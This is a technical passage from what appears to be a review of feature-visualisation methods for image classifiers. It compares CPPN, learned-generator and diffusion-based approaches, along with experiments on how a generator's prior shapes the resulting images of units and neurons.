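The notebook draws the same GoogLeNet channel with four activation functions: the paired arctangent, a version of it with the average removed, a normalised ReLU and the absolute value. Forms that appear in all four pictures are more likely to reflect the channel, and forms that appear in only one probably come from the CPPN. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the ReLU and absolute-value versions pass on 24 numbers per layer instead of 48 and so have only 4,347 parameters. All four also compute colour from position alone, so the comparison can't reveal a bias they share. Comparing the result with a Fourier image and with dataset examples would help detect some of these shared biases.

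### Smooth images that still fool a classifier

Removing the static does not guarantee that people can recognise the image. Nguyen and colleagues showed this in their 2014 work on fooling images, using evolved CPPNs instead of gradient ascent. Their CPPNs had sine, sigmoid, Gaussian and linear nodes. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, their algorithm kept the image to which AlexNet had given the highest probability for that class. It repeatedly mutated one of these images and replaced the stored image of any class in which the mutant scored higher.

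Nguyen et al. (2015) hoped that evolving CPPN images to raise AlexNet's confidence would produce recognisable pictures, because Picbreeder users had already bred CPPN images that both people and AlexNet could identify. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence across the classes was 88.11%, similar to its confidence in real photographs. Images evolved directly as pixels reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations. Many CPPN images scored 99.99% or more, but a person who did not know the intended class would not have named it.

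A viewer who is told the class can often find a reason for the label. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, "baseball" has red stitching on white, and "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many images repeat such a pattern. CPPNs tend to produce repetition, so Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand to test whether the classifier also played a part. In many images AlexNet's confidence fell slightly, so the repetition was partly a response to the classifier. They concluded that the network had learned parts and textures more than whole objects, and proposed their method as a way of visualising features.

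The fooling images also depended on the particular network. Two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights gave the same top label to about 64% of each other's fooling images, and both were at least 99% confident on only about 6% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave matching labels to about 20%.

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained AlexNet with CPPN fooling images added to the training set as a 1,001st class. Images evolved to fool the retrained network reached a median confidence of only 11.7%. They then tested this network on 70 recognisable images that people had bred on Picbreeder, which were unlike any CPPN images in its training set. It classified 45 of them (64%) as fooling images. CPPN images evidently share features that a classifier can detect whatever the image depicts, so those features cannot be evidence about the unit.

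The fooling images show that a CPPN can produce an image that gets a very high class probability without depicting the object. These results concern class probabilities and evolved networks, so gradient ascent on a hidden channel with an arctangent CPPN may still give clearer pictures.

### Looking inside the CPPN

Several recent papers study CPPNs themselves. A CPPN's only input is a position, so one can draw any hidden node as an image by colouring each position according to the node's activation. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared CPPNs from Picbreeder with CPPNs trained by gradient descent to output the same picture, such as a skull. Although the outputs matched, hidden nodes in the Picbreeder networks tended to draw orderly parts of the picture, while those in the trained networks split and mixed the parts. *Are UFOs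 Real?* (2026) shows this contrast for a butterfly, with simple, symmetric node images in the Picbreeder network and asymmetric ones full of high-frequency patterns in the trained network. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), changing the weights of the trained networks also changes the picture incoherently.

Gradient ascent also fits the CPPNs used in feature visualisation, so their hidden nodes probably have the same disorder. Only the finished picture is useful evidence about the unit. Every layer of a CPPN can be drawn, but the layers are not a breakdown of the unit into parts.

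The breeding may not need people, either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilds Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the parents. A CPPN image bred this way would also reflect the preferences of those trained networks.

### An untrained network and a trained one

A CPPN and a learned generator are both networks that output an image, and both greatly reduce the number of values to optimise, to 8,451 weights for the CPPN and a code of 4,096 numbers for the generator. But the generator also has a large set of fixed weights. In the version that the survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes, the generator was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from a classifier's activations, with an additional reward for realism. It therefore already contains information from those photographs when the optimisation for a particular unit begins.

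The program optimises all of the CPPN's weights, starting again from zero or random values for each unit. Photographs influence these weights only through the gradient of the network under study.

Suppose an eye appears in the image. An untrained CPPN has no bias towards eyes over other curved shapes of similar complexity, so the arrangement of pupil, iris and lid must come from the network under study, though the smooth outline may come from the CPPN. A learned generator may supply the whole eye, because it has learned from many photographs that faces have eyes. A CPPN's contribution is also easier to check than a generator's, because one can run the CPPN with random weights or a different activation function and see what it draws by itself.

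A CPPN reflects its designers' taste a little, since they choose its depth and activation function after looking at pictures, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* values the results partly as art. This influence is much weaker than that of training on more than a million photographs, and it is the same for every unit.

The architecture does not determine whether a network has learned to draw particular images. *Generating large images from latent vectors* (2016) uses a CPPN with random weights to draw abstract patterns, then trains the same network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network also takes a latent vector, a short list of numbers that selects the picture once the weights are fixed. If an image optimised through the untrained network contained a shape like a 3, that would be evidence about the unit being visualised, but after training the shape could simply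 be one that the network has learned to draw.

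## Learned generators as image priors

The digit-drawing CPPN was hard to interpret because training had stored digits in its weights. Methods that use a learned generator also depend on what training stores in the weights. Researchers first train a network on real images until nearly everything it generates looks like a photograph, then search its possible outputs for one that strongly activates a unit.

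A learned generator G turns a code y into an image G(y). The gradient passes back through the pixels and the generator to the code, and optimisation changes only the code, not the generator's weights. A step of size η on the code changes the image by about η · J Jᵀ g, as with a CPPN, but J here holds the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code. The columns of J are the changes the generator can make to the current image, and they are shaped by its training on photographs.

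Suppose the eight-pixel unit with weights 3, −1, 3, −1, 1, −3, 1, −3 is visualised through a generator that can only draw y₁ times the broad shape (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) plus y₂ times a finer one (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1). The gradient for the code (y₁, y₂) is (8, 0), so the image grows into the broad shape. The checkerboard excites the unit twice as strongly and would eventually appear with Fourier coordinates, but this generator cannot draw it.

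### A generator that undoes a classifier

In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced this approach under the name DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximisation). They used generators that Dosovitskiy and Brox had already published. Training one involves four networks:

- The encoder E is CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, cut off at a chosen layer. It turns a photograph x into a code y = E(x), and its weights stay fixed.
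- The generator G learns to turn the code back into the photograph. It has three fully connected layers and nine layers that enlarge a small grid of numbers into an image.
- The comparator C is CaffeNet up to its last pooling layer, also with fixed weights.
- The discriminator D learns to tell photographs from the generator's images.

Leaving out the weights of the terms, the generator minimises

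‖G(y) − x‖² + ‖C(G(y)) − C(x)‖² + (a penalty when D recognises G(y) as artificial)

The pixel term alone would give blurry images, because the code doesn't contain every detail. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5. The discriminator penalises such averages, so the generator learns to produce one plausible detail instead. This makes the image sharp, but some of the fine detail then comes from the generator's training and not from the code.

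With G finished, activation maximisation solves

ŷ = argmax over y of Φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005

where Φ is the unit's activation. The generator has only ever received codes that came from photographs, and nothing in its training defines which other codes are reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran validation photographs through the encoder, measured the spread σ of each number in the code, and clipped that number to the range from 0 to 3σ during optimisation. The lower limit is 0 because the encoder's layer never outputs negative values. Clipping improved the images substantially. It treats each number separately, though, so a code with all its numbers at 3σ would pass, although presumably no photograph produces one. The penalty on ‖y‖ discourages such codes only mildly.

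They chose λ, the learning rate and the number of steps by random search, keeping the settings whose images looked best. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was, so activation can't replace judging the images by eye. A group with different taste could have kept settings that give a different picture of the same unit.

### Why the layer matters

Nguyen and colleagues tried generators for codes from CaffeNet's layers 3, 5, 6 and 7. Codes from the convolutional layers (3 and 5) typically gave the same fragment repeated across the image. Codes from the fully connected layers gave coherent objects, and the best came from fc6, the first fully connected layer, whose code has 4,096 numbers.

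Activation maximisation works better with fc6 codes than with convolutional codes, whereas inversion usually gives much better copies from lower layers because they retain more detail. In inversion the code comes from a photograph, so its parts already fit together, but activation maximisation has to build the whole code from scratch. Each number in a convolutional code describes one small area, and the gradient adjusts it without coordinating it with the rest of the picture, so nothing determines whether there should be one robin or four. Each number in an fc6 code depends on the entire image and can encode the number or position of objects, so changing it moves all the pixels towards a common layout. Nguyen and colleagues add that convolutional codes are much longer, which may also make the search harder.

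They concluded that even CaffeNet's output layer captures a great deal of global structure, although the earlier fooling images had suggested that classifiers mostly learn parts and textures. This conclusion holds only if the layout comes from CaffeNet and not from the generator. They tested this with networks trained on deliberately altered photographs. To check for copying, they found the closest training photograph of the same class for each image, by pixels and by activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers, and saw no evidence of memorisation.

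### How far the generator transfers

The generator worked well for an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of places, producing images of scenes even though the generator had been trained on photographs of objects. Images were less sharp for a heavily modified network that classifies human actions in video. Among networks trained on ImageNet, quality was best for CaffeNet itself, worse for GoogLeNet, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that quality fell either because the networks differed more from CaffeNet or because the gradient weakens in deeper networks. Training a new generator for every network would avoid the mismatch, but they thought it would take too much computation.

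When the unit being visualised is in CaffeNet, the code consists of activations that CaffeNet itself computes. Optimising the code then means choosing fc6 activations that favour the unit and using G to generate an image that would produce them. A poor image from ResNet-50 may therefore show only that the generator relies on another network's features.

For hidden units, DGN-AM's images mostly agreed with those from an earlier method that used total variation and started from averaged photographs. DGN-AM gave more realistic colours and textures but drew the faces of people and animals badly. In the places network, one unit that people had linked to television screens also responded to people on television.

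The supplement to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* follows units during training. At first the image for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, and only after about 300,000 training steps did it show the clothing. Another experiment there activates two units at once by maximising

Φ₁ + Φ₂ − λ‖y‖ − γ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖

Without the last term, one unit often dominates the image, so "bell pepper" plus "candle" can produce only a pepper. With it, "American lobster" plus "candle" produced an image of people eating a lobster, an aspect of the lobster class that the single-unit image did not show.

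### Sampling for variety

DGN-AM tends to produce the same image from every starting point. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the image was always a close-up of one or a few flowers on a green background. The nine training photographs that activate the class most strongly also look like this, but random photographs of cardoons vary much more.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by treating the task as sampling. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a class is proportional to p(x) · p(class | x), where p(x) is how likely the image is in general and p(class | x) is the classifier's output. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives an update with three terms:

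x ← x + ε₁ · ∇log p(x) + ε₂ · ∇log p(class | x) + noise of size ε₃

The ε₁ term makes the image more like a generic photograph, the ε₂ term makes it more like the class, and the ε₃ noise term makes the process visit many images. Plain activation maximisation corresponds to (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) = (0, 1, 0). An L2 penalty corresponds to (λ, 1, 0), because it assumes that pixel values follow a normal distribution centred on zero, whose ∇log p(x) is proportional to −x. DGN-AM has the same form, with the code in place of the image.

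Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but the update needs only its gradient. A denoising autoencoder, a network R trained to remove a little noise of variance σ² from its input, supplies an estimate:

∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

Suppose a single pixel has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.01. The best denoiser divides its input by 1.01. For x = 2 it returns about 1.9802, and (1.9802 − 2)/0.01 is about −1.98, close to the true gradient of the log density, −2.

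Denoising pixels directly worked poorly because the model of photographs was bad and the images changed too slowly between steps. A seven-layer denoiser for fc6 codes gave images much like those of DGN-AM. The best version used the generator itself as part of the denoiser. This version generates an image from the code, encodes the image to get a new code, and moves the old code slightly towards the new one. This favours codes that a realistic image could have produced.

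Nguyen and colleagues set (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷), so the noise, which the theory needs for variety, was almost zero. Their images were still more varied than DGN-AM's, and the two methods differed only in the learned prior on the code. Raising ε₁ made the images generic. Nguyen and colleagues also confirmed that generators trained without the discriminator produced blurrier images.

The result was 227×227 images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, far more varied than before. These are images the classifier accepts as members of the class, whereas activation maximisation looks for the images that activate it most. The difference arises because the gradient of log p(class | x) with respect to the class's own score is 1 − p, which is almost 1 at the start but only 0.03 once the classifier is 97% confident. After that, the classifier has little further influence on the image.

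Variety is especially useful for hidden units. Unit 196 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer was already known as a face detector. The samples included human faces and dog faces, but also the windows of a house and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. A single image would have shown only one of these. A generator can still produce fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues used a captioning network, they got some unrecognisable pictures with high-scoring captions.

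### Optimising the inputs of a diffusion model

More recent methods use text-to-image diffusion models, which are trained on very large collections of captioned pictures. The best known in this literature is Stable Diffusion, which starts from an array of random numbers, the latent z_T. At each of T steps, a denoising network estimates the noise in the latent, and the program removes part of that noise. A decoder then turns the final latent z₀ into a picture.

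The text enters through the noise estimate:

ε̂ = ε(C) + w · (ε(C) − ε(∅))

C is the encoded prompt, ∅ is the encoding of an empty prompt (the null text), and w sets how strongly the picture follows the prompt. With a deterministic sampler, all the randomness comes from z_T, so the picture is a fixed, differentiable function of z_T, C and ∅.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) optimises the starting latent, along with a separate prompt encoding C_t and null text ∅_t for each denoising step. To visualise a unit in the last layer before the class scores, it maximises the unit's activation on the decoded picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes a prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers, so a run with 20 denoising steps optimises about 2.4 million variables, three times as many as the 786,432 values in the 512×512 picture. A small number of variables therefore doesn't explain why these images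 look natural.

One reason is that the search stays near its starting point. For one task, Augustin and colleagues took 15 optimisation steps with Adam, using a learning rate of 0.025 for the text encodings and 0.00025 for the latent. The latent's values have a typical size of 1 and can each move by only about 0.004 over the 15 steps, so changes to the text encodings probably cause most of the change in the picture. The denoising network also tends to remove adversarial patterns. Even so, Augustin and colleagues found it helpful to cut 16 random crops from each picture, add noise to them and average the loss, much as the methods without generators do.

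They need a good starting prompt for each unit, and find it automatically:

1. Take the five training photographs that excite the unit most.
2. Ask a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) to list the objects in them.
3. Generate eight pictures for each object with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by its name.
4. Start the optimisation from the prompt with the highest average activation.

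In a large ResNet variant, four units seemed to respond to water. For two of them, "water" was the best starting prompt, but the pictures it produced activated them only weakly. After optimisation, the pictures for each unit showed a different kind of water, and those made for one unit did not strongly activate the others. This cross-check tests the differences on the network and not just by eye. In other groups of similar units, the pictures differed between piles and chunks of reddish sand, or between yellow, withered and green leaves. The optimised pictures often activated a unit more than any training photograph did. However, each picture shows only one concept, and Augustin and colleagues don't aim for a complete list of the concepts a unit responds to.

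### Changing one thing in a photograph

A neuron counterfactual starts from a real photograph instead of a prompt. The program first finds a latent and null texts that reproduce the photograph, then raises or lowers the unit's activation while penalising changes to the main object. With S as a mask that is 1 on the object, the objective for raising it is

φ(x) − w₁ · ‖S ⊙ (z₀ − z_photo)‖² − w₂ · ‖S ⊙ (x − x_photo)‖²

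where φ is the activation, x the new picture, z₀ its latent, and z_photo the latent of the photograph. The background is free to change.

Augustin and colleagues applied this to units of a ResNet-50 that people had labelled as core (responding to the object) or spurious (responding to something around it) in the Salient ImageNet dataset. Raising the activation of a spurious unit important for the class "fiddler crab" enhanced the sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. A unit for "prairie chicken" had the same effect with dry grass. Optimising pixels directly reached higher activations but produced mostly artificial patterns, which usually lowered the confidence in the class.

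They also measured how much of each unit's heat map fell outside the object. The share was 0.77 to 0.86 for four spurious units and 0.31 to 0.50 for four core ones. They note that these figures are too high for both groups because the penalty forces most new activation into the background. The gap between the groups remains, however.

The same framework can maximise the difference between two classifiers' confidence in a class. In a comparison of a robust vision transformer with an ordinary one, the images that only the robust model recognised had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces with little texture. This fits other evidence that robust networks rely more on shape. A second comparison exposed mistakes by a CLIP classifier, and real photographs later confirmed them.

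DiG-IN also inherits Stable Diffusion's weaknesses, and its images for one unit show malformed hands and feet. If Stable Diffusion cannot draw something, the method cannot show that a unit responds to it. Feature visualisation can also be applied to generators. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* visualises features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5 and finds that how often a feature is active at a given denoising step doesn't determine how strongly an optimised image can excite it. One feature gave its strongest visualisation at a step where it was less active.

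### Optimising the prompt

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimise far fewer numbers. In the simplest version, the prompt is a start marker, one adjustable vector t and an end marker. The vector need not match any real word. The program maximises

E_z[ Φ(G(z, t)) ]

where z is the starting noise, drawn afresh at every optimisation step. With a fixed z, the vector would fit that one noise pattern and lose the ability to produce other images. This resembles random transformations, except that the average now runs over whole compositions and not over small shifts. The result is a prompt that yields any number of pictures. To keep the cost down, they use a faster kind of diffusion model that needs fewer than 10 denoising steps.

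Pennisi and colleagues used DiffExplainer to visualise the same CaffeNet as DGN-AM, and often got quite different pictures. For "bee", DGN-AM drew bees, while DiffExplainer drew flowers. DiffExplainer also drew dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled", and the US flag for "flagpole". Pennisi and colleagues argue that DGN-AM can draw only what its generator learned from ImageNet, so it hides the classifier's reliance on context. That is plausible, but the pictures alone don't prove it, because the flowers could also come from the text model's association between bees and flowers.

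Pennisi and colleagues asked 100 graduate students to rate how well an image matched the highlighted parts of real photographs. For a robust ResNet-50, DiffExplainer scored 3.08 out of 5 and pixel optimisation 2.40. Pennisi and colleagues also labelled features automatically as core or spurious, based on how much of each generated picture the named object covered. Agreement with Salient ImageNet was high for classes where people had labelled all the top features the same way, but only about 50% where the labels were mixed. They attribute the low agreement to the human labels, though their method is as likely a cause. The optimisation is also unstable, and some starting seeds produce unclear images.

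A vector that matches no word is hard to interpret, so *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the prompt to real words. It adjusts a set of vectors placed before a sentence with blanks, the language model BERT fills in the blanks, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence. A step that approximates picking one word keeps the whole chain differentiable. The gradient was too weak by the time it reached the adjustable vectors, so *DEXTER* adds a second objective that rewards BERT for repeating words that have worked well so far. On 30 classes, the average score was 75.4 with this objective and 11.8 without it.

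The score appears to be the number of pictures out of 100 that activated the target class. They compared four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

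For classes with core features, optimisation gained almost nothing over the class name, so Stable Diffusion's default depiction of the object was enough. Optimisation helped when the classifier relied on other features, which is also when an explanation is most useful. Scores varied widely between classes, and the comparison is unfair to DiffExplainer because its optimised vectors may lose much of their effect when turned into a caption.

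### Search without gradients

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, do not optimise an image at all. Their method, DiffEx, asks a vision-language model for a hierarchy of attributes, such as "beard" with "goatee" below it. A diffusion-based editor then adds each attribute to a set of real photographs, and the program measures

I(s) = | average score after adding attribute s − average score before |

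It starts with the broad attributes, keeps the most influential ones, and tries their subtypes, continuing only where a subtype has more influence than its parent.

Using DiffEx, Kazimi and colleagues found that a collar makes a pet classifier more likely to predict "dog". In a study of a bird classifier, participants identified the relevant attribute 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, against 76.5% with an older generator-based method and 53% with heat maps. Each edit has a name and a measured effect, so it is easier to check than an optimised picture. But DiffEx can find only attributes that the vision-language model lists and the editor can draw, so it could miss a pattern that has no name. Kazimi and colleagues applied it to classifier outputs, not to hidden units.

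### Steering a single denoising run

The newest approach returns to sampling. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for the collection of images that stays closest to natural images while reaching a given average activation. The answer is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of a natural image, s(x) the activation and β the strength of the steering. Suppose one natural image in 1,000 has an activation of 10 and the rest have 0. With β = 0.5 the exciting images make up 13% of the new collection, and with β = 1 they make up 96%.

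This is the formula of *Plug & Play Generative Networks* with exp(β · s) in place of the class probability. Zhou and colleagues use it to criticise ordinary activation maximisation, which finds the highest peak of such a distribution. That peak can be very different from a typical sample. For a code of 4,096 independent standard normal numbers, the most likely code is all zeros, yet almost every random code has a Euclidean length near 64.

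Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, samples from q in one run of a diffusion model. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished image, computes the activation for that estimate and nudges the noisy image along the gradient. It needs no prompt. They argue that prompts are a bottleneck because many features are too fine-grained to put into words.

They tested it on 100 features of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. The features came from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They tuned each method to reach a similar activation:

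| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP (image quality) | NRQM (image quality) | Human rating, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

The two quality scores are higher for natural-looking pictures, which favours a method that uses a diffusion model. The human ratings are more relevant but come from only four people, who judged whether a set of four images had a clear common meaning, not whether that meaning was the right one. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a natural-image prior can leave out unnatural patterns that the model relies on.

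### What each method adjusts and costs

| Method | What the program adjusts | Data behind the images | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGN-AM | A code of 4,096 numbers | ImageNet, through CaffeNet | One pass forward and back through two networks per step |
| Plug and Play | The same code, sampled | ImageNet, through CaffeNet | As DGN-AM, plus the encoder; 200 steps per run |
| DiG-IN | Starting latent and text encodings for every denoising step | Captioned web images | 20 optimisation steps of 20 denoising steps each |
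| DiffExplainer | One or more prompt vectors | Captioned images | Under 10 denoising steps per optimisation step |
| DEXTER | Vectors that steer BERT's choice of words | Captioned images, and BERT's training text | About 10 minutes per class |
| DiffEx | The choice of attributes | Captioned images, and a vision-language model's training data | Edits many photographs per attribute, without gradients |
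| EnergyDPS | The noisy image during denoising | Natural images | One denoising run, with a gradient at each step |

DiG-IN needs a lot of computation because each of its 400 denoising steps requires two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with the null text. That makes 800 forward passes through the denoising network and 800 backward passes. The intermediate results don't all fit in memory, so the program also recomputes them during the backward passes. Augustin and colleagues suggest using models that need only one to eight denoising steps. EnergyDPS avoids the outer optimisation loop. DGN-AM needs much less computation once its generator has been trained, but that generator suits networks that resemble CaffeNet.

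Generators trained on captioned web images can draw a wider range of things than those trained on ImageNet, so they can produce more different pictures that excite the same unit. Zhou and colleagues steered EnergyDPS with both a feature's activation and a score for how well the picture matched a fixed text prompt. Across four pictures, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the text score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the content changed substantially.

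## Whether a learned generator makes the explanation less transparent

Four EnergyDPS pictures activated the same feature almost equally but showed quite different things, so much of the content of any one picture cannot come from the feature. Critics of learned generators think this is typical, and that someone who sees only one picture cannot notice it.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) says that learned priors give the most photorealistic images, but that it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the prior. In 2023 Fel and colleagues wrote that generators bring "major biases" and make it "impossible to disentangle" the two contributions, though later in the same paper they call this only difficult. In 2025 Görgün and colleagues also described this as a key drawback of generators compared with traditional methods.

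None of the three papers tests the claim. Fel and colleagues left generator-based methods out of their benchmark because a generator trained on photographs is bound to score well on measures of resemblance to photographs. That is a fair reason, but it means the benchmark provides no evidence for or against the objection.

### Four complaints in one

The objection combines several complaints that call for different evidence.

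One way a generator makes the explanation less transparent is by filling in detail that makes no difference to the unit. When a program optimises pixels directly, a pixel that doesn't affect the unit keeps its starting value, so the viewer sees leftover grey or noise and can ignore it. If a number in the code doesn't affect the unit, it also keeps its starting value, but the generator turns it into something that looks like part of a photograph. In the earlier eight-pixel example, the gradient for the code (y₁, y₂) was (8, 0). If the search had started at y₂ = 0.5, the finer shape would have stayed in the finished image at half strength, although it adds nothing to the unit's activation.

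A generator also leaves out patterns it can't draw. If the unit responds even more strongly to a checkerboard but the generator can't draw one, a reader couldn't tell from that finished image.

The complaint about correlations is the most awkward one, because the main argument for optimising images was that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, the paper that introduced DGN-AM, argues that if an image synthesised for the lawn mower neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. This inference is reasonable for an image built pixel by pixel, but much weaker for one from DGN-AM's own generator, which learned from ImageNet photographs and may draw a lawn simply because it is drawing a mower.

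A learned generator makes the explanation depend on at least one more trained network, which is itself hard to explain. DiG-IN uses four: a vision-language model that lists objects for the starting prompt, a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder. If the picture for a unit shows sand, any of them could have introduced it. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because users only need to know what the generator adds and omits, not how it works inside, and researchers can measure both.

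### A stripe detector seen through an animal generator

Suppose a unit detects stripes. Its activation is 10 on an image of stripes alone, 7 on a zebra, whose stripes cover only part of the image, and 1 on a plain horse. Suppose also that the generator can draw only animals.

Activation maximisation might start from an image of a plain horse, which scores 1. Following the gradient changes the code in ways that add stripes to the coat, so the image becomes more like a zebra and the score rises to 7. The search stops there because no other animal scores higher. The final image shows a zebra standing in dry grass.

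A reader would probably call this unit a zebra detector and take 7 to be roughly its maximum. The legs, mane and eyes look like part of what it detects, although they contribute little or nothing. The grass is there because photographs of zebras usually contain grass. The most serious mistake is that the reader would expect the unit to respond weakly to a striped curtain, when it responds strongly.

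A search with a second generator, trained only on fabrics, might end at a striped cloth that scores 9, while a plain cloth might score 0.

| | With stripes | Without stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 7 | 1 |
| Cloth | 9 | 0 |

Stripes add 6 points to the unit's score on an animal and 9 on cloth. Replacing the zebra with striped cloth raises the score by 2, so the unit doesn't need the animal. The two pictures share the stripes, but not the mane or the weave.

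The fabric generator can also distinguish units that the animal generator can't. A true zebra detector might score 7 on a zebra, 1 on a plain horse and 2 on bare stripes. The animal generator would produce the same zebra for it, with the same score of 7. Its pictures can't distinguish the two units, because the units differ only on images it can't draw. With the fabric generator, the zebra detector would probably stay near 2.

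Two generators can still both fail to produce the same kind of image. Neither of these draws bare stripes, so nobody has yet seen the score of 10. But a researcher who suspects stripes after seeing the two pictures can draw some by hand and measure the response.

### One generator, several networks

If the generator stays the same and the network under study changes, systematic differences between the pictures must come from the network. The DGN-AM paper uses this idea to examine how much of the layout, colour and sharpness in its images came from the generator.

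They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each to distinguish 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other 1,000 contained altered ones. For one network, they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled the quarters. For another, they reordered the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green. For the third, they applied a Gaussian blur of radius 3. They then visualised output units from both halves of each network, using the same generator, trained only on ordinary photographs.

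Units trained on ordinary photographs often gave coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp detail. Units trained on altered photographs gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, matching the alteration each time.

The blurred case is probably the most informative, because the generator's training rewarded sharp images. The generator evidently doesn't impose normal layout, colour or sharpness on every image it produces. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these properties "are not exclusively produced by the prior", which is about as much as the test can support.

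The design also made the test easy to pass. Each network had to tell an ordinary brambling (a kind of finch) from an altered one, so layout, colour or sharpness was what distinguished one output unit from another. An ordinary CaffeNet never has to make that distinction, so it could recognise bramblings by their plumage and ignore how the parts are arranged. The generator might then supply the arrangement. The test therefore doesn't show that the well-formed birds in CaffeNet's pictures come from CaffeNet rather than the generator.

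A harder test would use a property that the network has no reason to learn. For example, one could train a network on photographs whose colour channels are shuffled at random within every class, so that hue carries no information about the label. If the picture for "lemon" were still yellow, the yellow would have to come from the generator.

The generator could draw all three alterations, so the test doesn't cover things the generator can't draw. The test also covered only output units, and its evidence is pictures rather than measurements.

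Other results from the same paper support the same conclusion as the altered images. Some units produced blobs of texture instead of a whole dog, or a school bus at the edge of the frame. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that such units had learned from varied photographs with no standard pose. A generator that forced every unit into a centred, complete object would not have produced these images.

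### Different data, different architectures

The transfer tests also kept the generator fixed. It produced convincing scenes for the places network, which was trained on the 2.5 million images in MIT Places. This shows that the generator can draw more than the categories it was trained on. But the ImageNet photographs in its training data have backgrounds, so scenes were not entirely new to it.

The decline in picture quality on other architectures is more worrying. ResNet-50 is more accurate than GoogLeNet, with the right label among its top five predictions for 93.3% of ImageNet photographs compared with 88.9%, but its pictures were worse. A viewer comparing the two sets would conclude that the better classifier had learned vaguer concepts.

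Nguyen and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between their two explanations, a mismatch with CaffeNet and a weakening gradient. On the mismatch, *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) notes that generators of this family are built on the features of a convolutional network and so represent images in a similar way to such networks, which may be why activation maximisation works so well with them. If so, the search is easy partly because the generator and the network are similar.

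A learned generator can fail on particular content, as DGN-AM's did with faces. A poor picture of a face unit could easily make the unit seem to have no clear meaning, and it took a comparison with an older method to show that the generator was at fault.

### One unit, two generators

The reverse experiment keeps the unit and changes the generator. Pennisi and colleagues did this informally when they compared the flowers DiffExplainer generated for "bee" with the bees DGN-AM generated, but they had no further test of which picture was closer to what the unit responds to.

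The most careful comparison comes from neuroscience. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) recorded from neurons in macaque monkeys while two generators produced images for the same neuron. DeePSim, the generator used by DGN-AM, takes a code of 4,096 numbers, while BigGAN takes 256 and draws realistic objects. A brain provides no gradient, so an evolutionary algorithm proposed new codes and kept those whose images made the neuron fire more. The two searches ran at the same time, with their images mixed together.

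A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level. The comparison covered three stages of the visual system: V1, the first cortical stage; V4, an intermediate stage; and PIT, a later stage important for recognising objects.

| Area | Successful searches with DeePSim | Successful searches with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
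| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Someone using only BigGAN would have found no images that V1 neurons responded to more strongly than the starting images. This failure is at least visible, because the firing rate doesn't rise. The PIT results are closer to the stripe example, because the two generators succeeded about equally often but often produced images of different things for the same site.

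At one PIT site, DeePSim's final image was a brown curved surface and BigGAN's was a bird-like creature on grass. The firing rates for the two sets of images did not differ significantly. Both images contained a similar curved edge, which in BigGAN's was the bird's neck. Seen alone, the BigGAN image would suggest a neuron selective for birds. At another site, the two images looked different overall, but each had an orange-red patch in the same place.

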